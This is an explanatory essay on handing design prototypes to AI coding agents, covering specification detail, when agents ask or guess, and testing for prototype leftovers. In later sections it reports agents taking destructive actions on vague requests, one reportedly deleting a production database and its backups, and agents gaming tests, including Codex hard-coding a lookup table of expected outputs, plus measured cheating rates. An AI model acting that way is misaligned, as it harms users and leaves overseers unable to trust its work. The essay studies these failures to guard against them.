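Advice varies on how realistic a prototype's contents should be. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results* reports that OpenAI tells designers who use GPT-5.4 to supply real content instead of placeholder text. The model then produces more suitable page structures and more believable copy. However, realistic invented details are harder to recognize as invented later. Most reviewers would notice "Acme Corp", but "Hartwell Supplies, $1,180.00" might go unnoticed because it looks like a real customer. Using real customer records would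 avoid that confusion but create a worse problem, since anyone with access to the prototype could read them.

A reasonable compromise is to use real content for whatever will stay on the page and obviously invented content for whatever won't. The firm's name, help text and button labels can be real from the start, which also leaves fewer placeholders to replace. A sample invoice can have a plausible date and amount and still belong to "Sample Customer Four". This keeps most of the benefit OpenAI describes, because the model still has text of realistic length and structure.

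### Whether spelling things out helps

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people wrote code from a description, without a prototype. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o. Half worked on a function that finds free times for a meeting, and half on one that checks whether a set of requests fits the available resources. Both descriptions were vague in places. The meeting description, for example, referred to "typical working hours" without saying what they were.

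Onagh and Nayebi divided the participants into three groups of 24. The first could start prompting immediately. The second had to complete a template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third had to spell out the program's behavior in more detail, including edge cases, forbidden behavior, rules for choosing between valid results, and invariants (properties that must hold in every correct run). Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

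| | No specification | Template | Behavior spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Failure rate on invariants | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Failure rate on omitted constraints | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Failure rate on unsupported assumptions | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Failure rate on edge cases | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Error in participants' estimates of their pass rate, in percentage points | +22.8 | +5.7 | −22.2 |

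The template reduced failures by only 8.7 percent, while spelling out the behavior reduced them by 47.2 percent. Unsupported assumptions, the closest thing in the study to a hard-coded dollar sign, fell by more than half. But only one of the 24 people who spelled out the behavior got a program that passed every test.

In a simple comparison, the groups differed by much more than chance would explain. An adjusted analysis also found about half as many failures with detailed specifications as with none, but the margin of error was wide, from 24 to 93 percent as many. This result was no longer statistically significant after Onagh and Nayebi corrected for making several comparisons.

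Participants without a specification greatly overrated their programs, while those who had spelled out the behavior greatly underrated theirs. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as improved calibration, although the two errors were about the same size. Underrating is the safer error for the invoice page, because someone who distrusts the page is more likely to try a refused card before customers do.

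One result seems to count against acceptance criteria. Specifications that included them had 0.37 times the odds of passing a test, while those with functional requirements had 2.80 times the odds. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that people may write more acceptance criteria for harder specifications, and they don't conclude that the criteria do harm. A simpler explanation is that the second group's template had a line for acceptance criteria and the third group's, as printed in the study, did not. The reverse was true of functional requirements. From the average scores, the third group's odds of passing a test were 21.62/11.38, or 1.90, and the second group's were 13.33/19.67, or 0.68. Dividing the third group's odds by the second's gives 2.80, so the reported odds ratios probably reflect which group people were in, and they can't show which part of a specification helped.

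Onagh and Nayebi acknowledge that the experiment also can't separate the effect of the written specification from the effect of the thinking that went into it. The number and length of participants' prompts didn't explain the benefit. Participants who included more of their specification in their prompts failed fewer tests on average (14.06 against 19.46), but this difference wasn't significant after adjustment. If the benefit comes mostly from thinking, a product manager who has an AI model write the note will benefit less than one who works through the table.

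ChatGPT-4o is much weaker than the models that run coding agents now, and it had no project to search. A current agent would probably guess more of the missing rules correctly, and it could find the five currencies in the billing code. But it couldn't learn by searching that the firm wants no delete button unless someone had written that down.

### How much to write down

*Design Handoff Notes* (gokbeyinac, 2026) offers a prompt that makes a model write a handoff document in which "every value is explicit, every state is defined", so that the coding agent has no questions to ask. For the invoice page, such a document would be long, and someone would have to review it all. It could also turn accidental details of the prototype into requirements. A model working only from the prototype would record the dollar sign as carefully as the blue, and the coding agent would then have written instructions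 to keep it.

An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly warns that mistakes of this kind are hard to diagnose. The code looks coherent and may pass every test the team wrote, because the tests contain the same mistake. It also argues that more text can make an agent less reliable. As plans, examples and old criteria accumulate, the agent has more trouble telling instructions from text left over from earlier work.

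Starting from a rough prompt also takes work, since somebody has to review each version and explain what is wrong with it. The essay proposes a modest form of specification-driven development, in which a team writes a specification first and has the agent build from it. It suggests asking one agent to "draft the smallest spec that would let another agent implement this safely", including its assumptions, open questions, and what the work should leave out. A different agent then looks for ways to meet every written criterion and still defeat the purpose.

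A check like this would probably find a gap in the note for the invoice page. The note allows an invoice to read "Paid" only after the payment company confirms the payment, but it doesn't cover a customer who clicks Pay again while the first payment is pending. A page could meet every criterion and still charge that customer twice.

The essay recommends more detail for predictable tasks that are easy to test, such as connecting to an outside service, and less for exploratory ones, where limits on the result are enough. The invoice page involves both kinds of work, so payments and currencies deserve precise criteria, while a sentence can cover most of the layout. This recommendation is one practitioner's judgment and is not based on measurements, but it fits the experiment, in which a few well-chosen rules about behavior mattered more than having a structured document.

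It may also explain why that experiment's results differ from those of Deng and colleagues, who found that detailed requests with technical instructions did worse than short ones. Onagh and Nayebi's participants instead had to describe what the program should and shouldn't do. Nobody has compared the two kinds of detail directly, but Bradner's advice against imposing a method seems sensible for a handoff note too.

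A specification also needs to be kept up to date. In the second part of their experiment, Onagh and Nayebi added a requirement, such as no meetings after 3 p.m. on Fridays, and asked participants to revise their programs. Four of the 24 programs with detailed specifications then failed tests they had previously passed, compared with two in each of the other groups. The affected programs failed about one of these tests each in the detailed group and in the group with no specification, and between four and five in the template group. Eight affected programs are too few for firm conclusions, but Onagh and Nayebi suggest that old requirements may continue to influence a model after they change.

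Reaser's team dealt with this by keeping the specification next to the code and having Claude update it first whenever they changed their minds. The O'Reilly essay recommends deleting passages once the code and tests express them, and keeping the reasons, exclusions and safety rules that code can't express well. References to a source also stay accurate longer than copied details. If the firm adds a sixth currency next year, a note that lists five will be wrong, but a reference to the billing code will still be right.

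## Deciding when the agent should ask and when it should assume

Even a careful handoff note leaves some points open. The note for the invoice page lists the date format as undecided and doesn't cover what happens when a customer clicks Pay twice. For either one, the agent can search the project for an answer, ask someone, or choose an answer itself and continue. Experiments suggest that agents choose for themselves too often, and often without showing any doubt.

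### Silent guesses

Several methods for detecting unclear requests rely on the expectation that a model's answers will vary between readings if it answers an ambiguous request repeatedly. They have the model write several programs for the same request, run them on the same inputs, and treat any difference in the outputs as a sign that the request needs clarifying.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested this assumption on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, using three well-known sets of programming tasks and versions of them that researchers had deliberately weakened. The three weakened versions of MBPP, a set of 378 beginner-level problems, made the descriptions ambiguous, left out requirements, or added contradictions. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and Richter and Papadakis checked whether all ten behaved identically.

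All ten programs agreed on 50 to 73 percent of the weakened MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of weakening. They agreed and were all wrong on 23 to 55 percent, compared with 10 to 16 percent for the original descriptions. Even some of the originals were unclear. One task was to return the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

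Weakening the descriptions did less harm on HumanEval, and on LiveCodeBench it didn't increase unanimous wrong answers. The descriptions in both sets include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for what the text leaves out. A well-chosen example can settle an open point, as the line about ¥5,000 does in the handoff note.

Sampling more programs helps only up to a point. If a model builds the invoice page for several currencies in 5 percent of its attempts and for dollars only in the rest, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten attempts will all be for dollars only and the check will find nothing. For a reading that appears in 1 percent of attempts, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Richter and Papadakis estimate that taking 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared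 with about $13 for ten samples each. If the model always treats the dollar signs as a requirement, no number of samples will expose the problem.

Even prompts that experts have written and reviewed can be underspecified. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, classifies 29 of the 113 prompts in DeepSWE this way. For two that it examines closely, every audited attempt passed the official tests but was based on a different reading of the prompt from the benchmark's own solution.

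A silent guess is more dangerous when the agent can change a running system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on operations work, such as deleting old branches of code, restarting services and rolling back releases. Each of the 69 tasks had 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. A vague wording might refer to "the old one" when several branches fit. The agents could run commands without getting approval for each one.

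The five combinations of agent and model acted in 48 to 83 percent of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 56 to 68 percent of the time, or in 27 to 46 percent of all runs. An unclear target hurt results the most. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9 percent were correct and stayed within bounds when the request named its target exactly, compared with 8.6 percent when the target was vaguest.

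How often the agents asked a question depended on both the model and the software running it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent of runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5 percent when it ran in Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex but 10.5 percent in another agent, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask. Most of these models are small, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current agents.

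Agents asked more often when the target was less clear, but not consistently more often when the purpose was less clear. "Which branch do you mean?" is an easy question to think of, because the agent can see the candidates. A prototype can make the right question harder to think of, because the dollar signs make it seem already answered. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. Replacing a detail in the instructions with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail may have made the gap easier to notice.

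### How clarification methods find a question

*ClarifyGPT* (2023) was an early attempt to make models ask about unclear programming requests. It relies on the kind of disagreement that Richter and Papadakis studied, and works as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for the request.
2. The method runs them on the same inputs and groups the programs that behave alike.
3. If there is more than one group, the model writes a question about the difference between them.
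4. The user answers, the model adds the answer to the request, and the process starts again.
5. Once all the programs behave alike, the method returns one of them.

For the invoice page, some programs might display 5,000 yen as ¥5,000 and others as ¥50.00. The model would then ask how to display yen amounts. But if every program used a dollar sign, the method would go straight to the last step without asking about currencies.

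When Richter and Papadakis simulated this process with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, its success rate rose from 36.4 to 46.8 percent after one round of questions, and to 51.3 percent after about four. Its success rate with the original descriptions was about 76 percent. On 23 percent of the tasks, the model never asked anything because its programs were all wrong in the same way. Some of its questions also missed the main problem. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about empty lists.

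TiCoder, published in 2024, instead generates tests, asks the user for feedback on them, and uses the feedback to rank candidate programs, according to *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026). A test for the invoice page might check that an invoice for 4,000 euros displays "$4,000". A product manager who can't read code could see at once that the currency is wrong.

CONTRA, Fang and colleagues' own method, generates questions first and then checks whether the answers would change the program's results. The model lists as many questions as it can and writes two plausible answers to each. It drops any question that is irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs for one answer agree on a result and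 at least two of the three for the other answer agree on a different result. The model then asks the remaining questions one at a time, skipping any that an earlier answer has settled.

With this method, the model could ask about currencies even if it would otherwise only have built a dollar page, provided it thinks of the question. It would write one set of programs for "dollars only" and another for "the currency on the invoice", and the two sets would produce different results for a euro invoice.

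Fang and colleagues tested these methods with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on short programming tasks from which annotators had deleted details. Each method could ask up to five questions per task, and the annotators had written down which questions were needed. The averages were:

| Method | Share of its questions that were needed | Share of the needed questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
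| A prompt to ask a question or write the code | 42% | 19% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

CONTRA did best on both measures, but its final programs were only slightly better than those from the plain prompt. With GPT-5.5, 64.6 percent passed the tests, compared with 62.5 percent for the plain prompt. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.3 percent passed, compared with 56.1 percent. The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly, in which case asking about them would not have helped.

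### How often agents ask, and what they gain

The models of 2025 asked too few questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced the tasks they later used to test CONTRA. The tasks needed an average of about 1.6 questions each, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason before it answered made no real difference to its questions. When a task had two missing details, even the best model asked about both only 8 percent of the time.

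Newer models still varied widely in how often they asked questions. Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from software repair tasks and let agents question a simulated user, another AI model that had the full instructions. GPT-5.2 asked something in 81 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking, but across all the study's tasks, an AI judge found that it sought too much clarification in 38 percent of the runs where it asked a question.

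In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks that models could rarely solve without asking questions. They withheld three to five pieces of information from each task and rejected tasks that models could solve without them more than 5 percent of the time. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions covering 35 percent of the missing pieces, and only 26 percent of its questions concerned one of them. Its success rate was 9 percent, compared with 69 percent when it had all the information. The benchmark's design enlarges this drop, because missing one piece usually means failing the task. In a task with four missing pieces, an agent with an 80 percent chance of finding each would find them all only 41 percent of the time.

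In the most recent study, *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could inspect the project files and question a simulated client without limit, and then had to build the software with no further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67 of the 100 tasks. Li and colleagues also tested two cheaper models in two other experiments, one without a client and one with the full requirements given from the start. The table compares the results of all three experiments.

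| Tasks | Model | Couldn't ask | Could ask | Had all the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software for a client | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| New software for a client | GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Software tasks with 3 to 5 hidden points | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0 | 9% | 69% |
| Software tasks with 3 to 5 hidden points | GPT-5.4 | Near 0 | 1% | 67% |
| Repairs with 1 or 2 details removed | GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 88% |
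| Repairs with 1 or 2 details removed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 96% |

The freelance results are based on one attempt per task, while in the other results a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The last column for the repairs also covers a slightly different mix of tasks, so the difference between 91 and 88 percent means little.

Asking helped most when the agent couldn't have guessed the answer. A model may be able to guess how to format the output of a programming puzzle, but it can't guess which cancellations a particular client refunds. The five currencies are more like the refund policy, since the agent would struggle to guess the answer unless it could read the billing code.

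Li and colleagues instructed the agents to clarify critical details, so their results don't show how often an agent would ask unprompted. Even so, the agents stopped asking early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the initial request, depending on the model.

The instructions also included a sentence that would suit any prototype handoff: "Existing source behavior is evidence, not proof of the Client's intended new behavior."

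The agents completed many more tasks when they asked all their questions before coding than when they could alternate between the two. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49 percent of the tasks when it asked first and 26 percent when it could alternate. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 39 percent and 13 percent, respectively. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their old assumptions with the new answers, and the code written under those assumptions was still there.

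But an agent can also ask too early. On Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61 percent of the hidden points when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. So for the invoice page, the agent should probably read the prototype and the billing code, then ask, then build.

A question is also only useful if the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) compared answerable and unanswerable questions about software faults in *Asking What Matters*. Answerable questions tended to concern things the user could observe, such as the address in an error message, while unanswerable ones concerned the program's internal state. A product manager can say whether any customers pay in yen, but probably not whether the database stores amounts in the smallest unit of each currency.

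Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions. An agent that received the answers fixed 36.8 percent of the faults, about the same as with GPT-5's questions, but with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. They also found that extra questions often didn't help, or made results slightly worse by adding irrelevant material.

Nearly all of these experiments used simulated users, who reply immediately and never get tired of questions. An earlier study by the same group, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reported that interaction improved agents' results by up to 74 percent. Gains like these show how much good answers help an agent, but they don't account for the time and effort a person spends giving them.

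### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the expected cost of guessing is higher than the cost of the question. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong, R is the cost of redoing the work, and q is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

p × R > q

Suppose the agent building the invoice page has no access to the billing code. It estimates a 30 percent chance that its guess about currencies is wrong, and fixing the page later would take 40 minutes. The expected rework from guessing is 0.30 × 40, or 12 minutes. If the product manager needs three minutes to read and answer a question, the agent should ask.

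The agent also has to decide whether to split a long list of invoices into pages or let customers scroll. Changing this later would also take 40 minutes, but there is only a 2 percent chance that the firm would object to pages. The expected rework is 0.8 minutes, so the agent should choose pages and record the choice.

| Open point | Chance of a wrong guess | Rework | Expected cost of guessing | What to do |
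|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 30% | 40 minutes | 12 minutes | Ask |
| Pages or scrolling | 2% | 40 minutes | 0.8 minutes | Assume and record |
| Order of the invoices | 40% | 2 minutes | 0.8 minutes | Assume and record |

The agent is quite likely to be wrong about the order of the invoices, but the order takes so little time to change that asking isn't worthwhile. If a wrong guess would instead take 40 minutes to fix and a question takes three, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 3/40, or 7.5 percent, even if its guess is probably right.

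All these numbers are invented, and an agent could only estimate them roughly, but a rough estimate is often enough. For example, the agent should ask about the currencies at either a 10 percent or a 60 percent chance of guessing wrong.

The formula assumes that the answer will settle the matter. If the product manager knows the right currencies only half the time, the question saves an expected 6 minutes instead of 12. That still justifies asking, although someone in finance might be better to ask. The agent should search first wherever it can. If it finds the currencies in the billing code, a wrong guess becomes very unlikely, so asking would save almost no time.

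Pu and colleagues state a similar rule in words. They count interruption, delay and loss of the user's trust as downsides of asking, and leave the calculation to future work. They tested whether an agent responds to how much a question would burden the user by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was a busy executive.

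Asking questions raised the agent's average task progress by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The 142 extra questions to the waiting user therefore added 8.9 points, so each was worth roughly half as much as an average question to the executive. The agent seems to have dropped its less valuable questions first, as the rule recommends. A user can make use of this by stating in the request how welcome questions are.

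### What the rule leaves out

Minutes of rework are a poor measure of irreversible damage. Even a small chance of error is too much when the agent is about to test the Pay button with a customer's real card or delete the firm's only copy of its old invoices. The agent should get confirmation before such actions, whatever the formula gives, but it might not do so on its own. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would affect a shared or production system. They recommend keeping human approval for high-stakes operations and having the surrounding system block dangerous commands in case the agent doesn't stop.

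In 2026, an agent at a company called PocketOS was reportedly working on a test version of the company's system when it deleted the real database and its backups.

The harm from a wrong guess also depends on who discovers it, and when. The product manager might notice the dollar signs the same afternoon, when fixing them takes 40 minutes. If customers find them first, the firm may also have to correct bills and apologize. The agent can sometimes reduce this risk without asking. Nobody has chosen a date format, for example, but the agent can write "April 3, 2026", which no customer will mistake for March 4, and the firm can still change the format later.

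If the user is away, waiting for an answer can delay the work by hours. Suppose the agent reaches the currency question at six in the evening and the product manager will be back at nine the next morning. Waiting would hold up the page for 15 hours, while guessing would lead to an expected 12 minutes of rework. The agent should send the question, work on parts of the page that don't depend on the answer, and then continue with its best guess. It should also keep the currency logic in one place, so that a late answer is easy to apply.

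Asking several questions together can take less of the user's time than asking them separately, because much of that time goes to switching tasks. If it takes two minutes to switch to the agent's question and one minute to answer, ten separate questions take 30 minutes and ten together take 12. But people may answer a long list carelessly. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but someone who almost always clicks "yes" could easily approve one that wasn't.

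The most serious problem is that the agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong. If it treated the three invoices in dollars as a random sample of the firm's business, it would put the chance that a dollars-only page is wrong at about 6.7 percent, as in the earlier calculation. It would then expect a guess to waste 2.7 minutes on average, slightly less than a question would take, so it would apply the rule correctly and build the wrong page without asking. If it knew that a design tool had invented the invoices, it would keep its original estimate of 90 percent and expect a guess to waste 36 minutes.

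Richter and Papadakis found that sampling several answers doesn't reliably expose this kind of overconfidence. The agent can instead score its uncertainty at every step. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a scale from 0, where the goal settles every detail, to 1, where critical details are missing. A score of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. If the score reaches a set threshold, the agent has to ask.

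The prompt is useful because it makes the agent consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid result. But the score measures only how much the goal leaves open, so an agent might treat the choice of a gray for a border like the choice of payment rules. A user could improve the prompt by also having the agent estimate how much harm a mistake would do. The agent could still give the currencies a low score if it treats the prototype as having settled them, which is another reason to label sample data before the handoff.

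### Interviews, plans, versions and logs

A user can also find out what the agent is unsure about without waiting for it to interrupt. Anthropic's field guide to Claude Fable 5, written by employee Thariq Shihipar, describes several ways to do this. These are one practitioner's methods, and the guide includes no measurements of how well they work.

Shihipar has Claude interview him before it starts building. His sample prompt asks for one question at a time and prioritizes questions "where my answer would change the architecture", since a wrong guess on those takes the most work to fix. For the invoice page, Claude should ask about currencies and logins before it asks what order to list the invoices in. The interview also fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents do better when they ask before they code. In the real freelance conversations their tasks are based on, about 69 percent of the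 requirements that clients added after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

An interview doesn't help much when neither side knows what to ask. For unfamiliar work, Shihipar asks Claude for a "blind spot pass", in which it looks for things the user hasn't considered and explains them. For example, Claude could tell a product manager who has never dealt with online payments that a payment can stay pending for a day. Telling Claude what the user already knows helps it concentrate on the rest.

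For matters of taste, showing the user several versions can work better than asking questions. Shihipar often can't describe the design he wants but recognizes it when he sees it, so he asks for one page with four very different designs.

To check an assumption about behavior, the user should ask for versions that differ in that behavior, such as one page with a single currency and another with several. The firm would learn nothing about currencies from four layouts that all show dollars, and the repetition could make the dollars look more deliberate. Each version also brings new incidental details, so choosing one for its layout shouldn't make everything else in it binding.

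A plan lets the user correct a choice before the agent builds on it. Shihipar asks Claude to begin with "the decisions I'm most likely to tweak", including the structure of the data and anything users will see, and to leave routine changes to the end. A plan for the invoice page might start like this:

> - Currency: dollars only, because all three sample invoices use dollars.
> - Login: the firm's existing customer login.
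> - Refused cards: show the reason and let the customer try again.

The product manager may never have thought to mention currencies but could spot the mistake in the first line within seconds. The reason given there also helps, because the product manager may know that the design tool made up the invoices. If the line were on the fourth page, after a list of files to edit, the product manager might never read it.

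Some problems appear only once the work has begun. Shihipar asks Claude to keep a file of implementation notes. If something forces Claude to depart from the plan, it should "pick the conservative option, log it under 'Deviations', and keep going". This works well for choices that aren't worth a question, but the conservative option has to be one the firm can easily reverse. If the agent simply picks the option closest to the prototype, it might keep the dollar signs and log that as the conservative choice.

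A log can include only the decisions that the agent noticed making. To find others, Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA that works inside Claude Code and reviews the code after the agent finishes. One AI model extracts the decisions from the agent's own report, while another examines the request and the changes without reading that report. Across 40 small tasks, the two models found 262 decisions, of which 116 (44 percent) came only from the independent review, 89 came only from the agent's report, and 57 came from both. Fang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these decisions a developer would have wanted to change.

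In one demonstration, a developer asks an agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library called Requests. The agent adds it and reports that the work is complete. A review then lists five decisions the developer might want to check. For example, Brotli works only with a newer version of another library than Requests requires, so some users would get the old behavior even though the documentation described the new one. The coding cost 47 cents and the review cost 23 cents.

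A log entry is also much more useful if it explains what the agent was unsure about. In Fang and colleagues' test, only 2.9 percent of the decisions in Claude Code's ordinary reports stated what the request had left open, what the agent chose, and what else it could have chosen. With the review, 46.3 percent did. "Added currency formatting" would tell the product manager almost nothing, but an entry with all three parts is easy to check:

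> I couldn't tell from the request which currencies customers use, so I displayed every amount in dollars, as in the prototype. I could instead use the currency on each invoice's record, which would take about 40 minutes to add.

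## Checking the finished work for leftovers from the prototype

If the agent took the dollar signs for granted, they may be missing from both its log and a review of its decisions, so someone also has to test the page itself. A product manager can do much of this in a browser, with help from an engineer or the agent to load new records and switch off services. The tests should run on a separate copy of the page, connected to the payment company's test mode, so that no customer is charged.

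### Six checks, starting with the quickest

The check should start with a search of the product for everything the prototype invented, including "Acme Corp", lorem ipsum phrases and the three invoice amounts, and for telltale words such as "demo" and "mock". The search should cover the code and the database, where the agent may have loaded the sample invoices. It finds leftovers in places that testers rarely open, such as payment confirmation emails. It can't find words inside images or anything that is missing. Searching for the dollar sign also works badly because JavaScript uses it for other purposes.

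Next, the tester should replace the sample records with ones that differ in every respect, including the number of invoices. Whatever stays the same on the page is either fixed text or a leftover. To tell which, the tester needs to know what should change, but doesn't need to work out exactly what the page should show. This check would catch a fault like the one in the drone simulator, which reported the same results for every setting. But it misses leftovers that fit both the old and new records. If both sets of invoices are in dollars, for example, a dollar sign left over from the prototype will still look correct.

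The next check uses extreme records, such as customers with no invoices, one invoice, or 900, a 70-character name, and amounts in euros and yen. Choosing these deliberately works better than copying a few real invoices at random. If 1 percent of the firm's invoices are in yen, ten random ones have a 90 percent chance (0.99¹⁰) of including none. This check can still miss a fault that appears only when two conditions occur together, such as a long name on an overdue invoice.

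After that, the tester can make each outside call fail, a technique called fault injection. The invoice page depends on a billing service, a login service and a payment company, and each can return an error, respond too late, or send back nothing. If invoices still appear while the billing service is off, they may be the prototype's samples. The check covers only the calls the tester knows about, so it helps to list them from the code first.

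Refusals need separate tests because a service that refuses a customer is working normally. The tester should enter a wrong password, open the page's address without logging in, and log in as one customer and try to open another's invoice. For payments, the tester can use a test card that the payment company always refuses, then check the result in the company's own records, since the page could show "Paid" even if no money moved. These tests find a fake login or payment, but they are much less thorough than a full security audit.

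Finally, the tester should compare every screen with the list of binding features in the handoff note. This catches required details lost in the rebuild, but it will miss any binding feature that nobody listed. Comparing the screens with screenshots of the prototype would be easier, but it would flag every correct replacement, such as the firm's name in place of "Acme Corp". The tester should check the header's color code in the browser's developer tools, because few people could spot a slightly different blue by eye.

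| Check | What the tester does | Correct page | Faulty page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for "Acme Corp" in the code and database | Only test files contain it | The payment email is signed "Acme Corp" |
| New records | Swaps the three invoices for five different ones | Five new invoices | The three old ones |
| Extreme records | Logs in as a customer with no invoices | A message that there are none | A blank page |
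| Extreme records | Opens an account with 900 invoices | A manageable list, with a way to reach the rest | All 900 rows at once, or only the first few |
| Extreme records | Adds an invoice for 5,000 yen | ¥5,000 | $5,000 or ¥50.00 |
| Failed calls | Turns off the billing service | A message that invoices are unavailable | Three invoices from the prototype |
| Refusals | Enters a wrong password | No entry | The customer's invoices |
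| Refusals | Pays with a refused card | An explanation, and the invoice stays unpaid | "Paid" |
| Binding features | Reads the header's color code | #1A4F8B | The component library's default |
| Binding features | Looks for a delete button | None | One beside each invoice |

### Tests are examples too

Automated tests can miss leftovers from the prototype, even though a user may take a full set of passes as proof that the page works. Coding agents usually run these tests before they report that they have finished, but each test is also an example, with one input and its expected output. Suppose the input is an invoice for 5000 cents and the expected output is "$50.00". The agent could pass with code that formats any amount in any currency, code that formats only dollars, or code that always returns "$50.00". If the agent wrote the tests from the prototype, they will probably use dollars too.

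*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing tests can overstate an agent's success. Agents attempted 30 large programming tasks, the biggest of which was an operating system kernel, and could run a visible set of tests that covered each feature separately. A hidden set tested the same features in combination, without adding requirements. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings but did much worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points.

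The clearest case of hard-coding came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and delivered a program that looked up the answers there. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The software managing the run discarded that compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

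Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together, such as a database that could join two tables or group rows but couldn't do both in one query. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking". That term is misleading because an agent that tried honestly and found the combinations too hard would produce the same gap. Their figures are better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than of how often agents hard-code.

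Adding more visible tests didn't reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points.

A more direct way to measure cheating is to give a model coding problems that it can't solve honestly. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rate as 37.5 percent, or 20.0 percent with a prompt against cheating. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0 and 37.5 percent. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3 to 3.8 percent with the prompt, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0 to 31.6 percent. An agent building an invoice page would probably cheat less often, because it can succeed honestly.

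Anthropic recommends a prompt to discourage hard-coding. It asks for a solution that works for all valid inputs and includes the sentence "Tests are there to verify correctness, not to define the solution." If a test is wrong or the task is infeasible, the agent should tell the user instead of working around it. This would help if an old test expected "$5,000" for an invoice in yen. But the agent still has to decide which values can vary. If it believes the firm bills only in dollars, it can put a dollar sign in the template and reasonably think it has followed the prompt.

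An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test. *Loop Engineering* (Gibbs, 2026) recommends keeping the checks and their expected results where the agent that builds the software can't alter them. For the invoice page, the firm could hide the replacement records from that agent too. Once the agent has seen a record that failed, that record becomes another visible example, so the next round of testing should use a new one.

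### The database that stopped storing data

Hidden records matter even when a program passes every test. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.7 build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents were to make each store as fast as possible, and it had to pass tests that checked whether it returned the value last saved.

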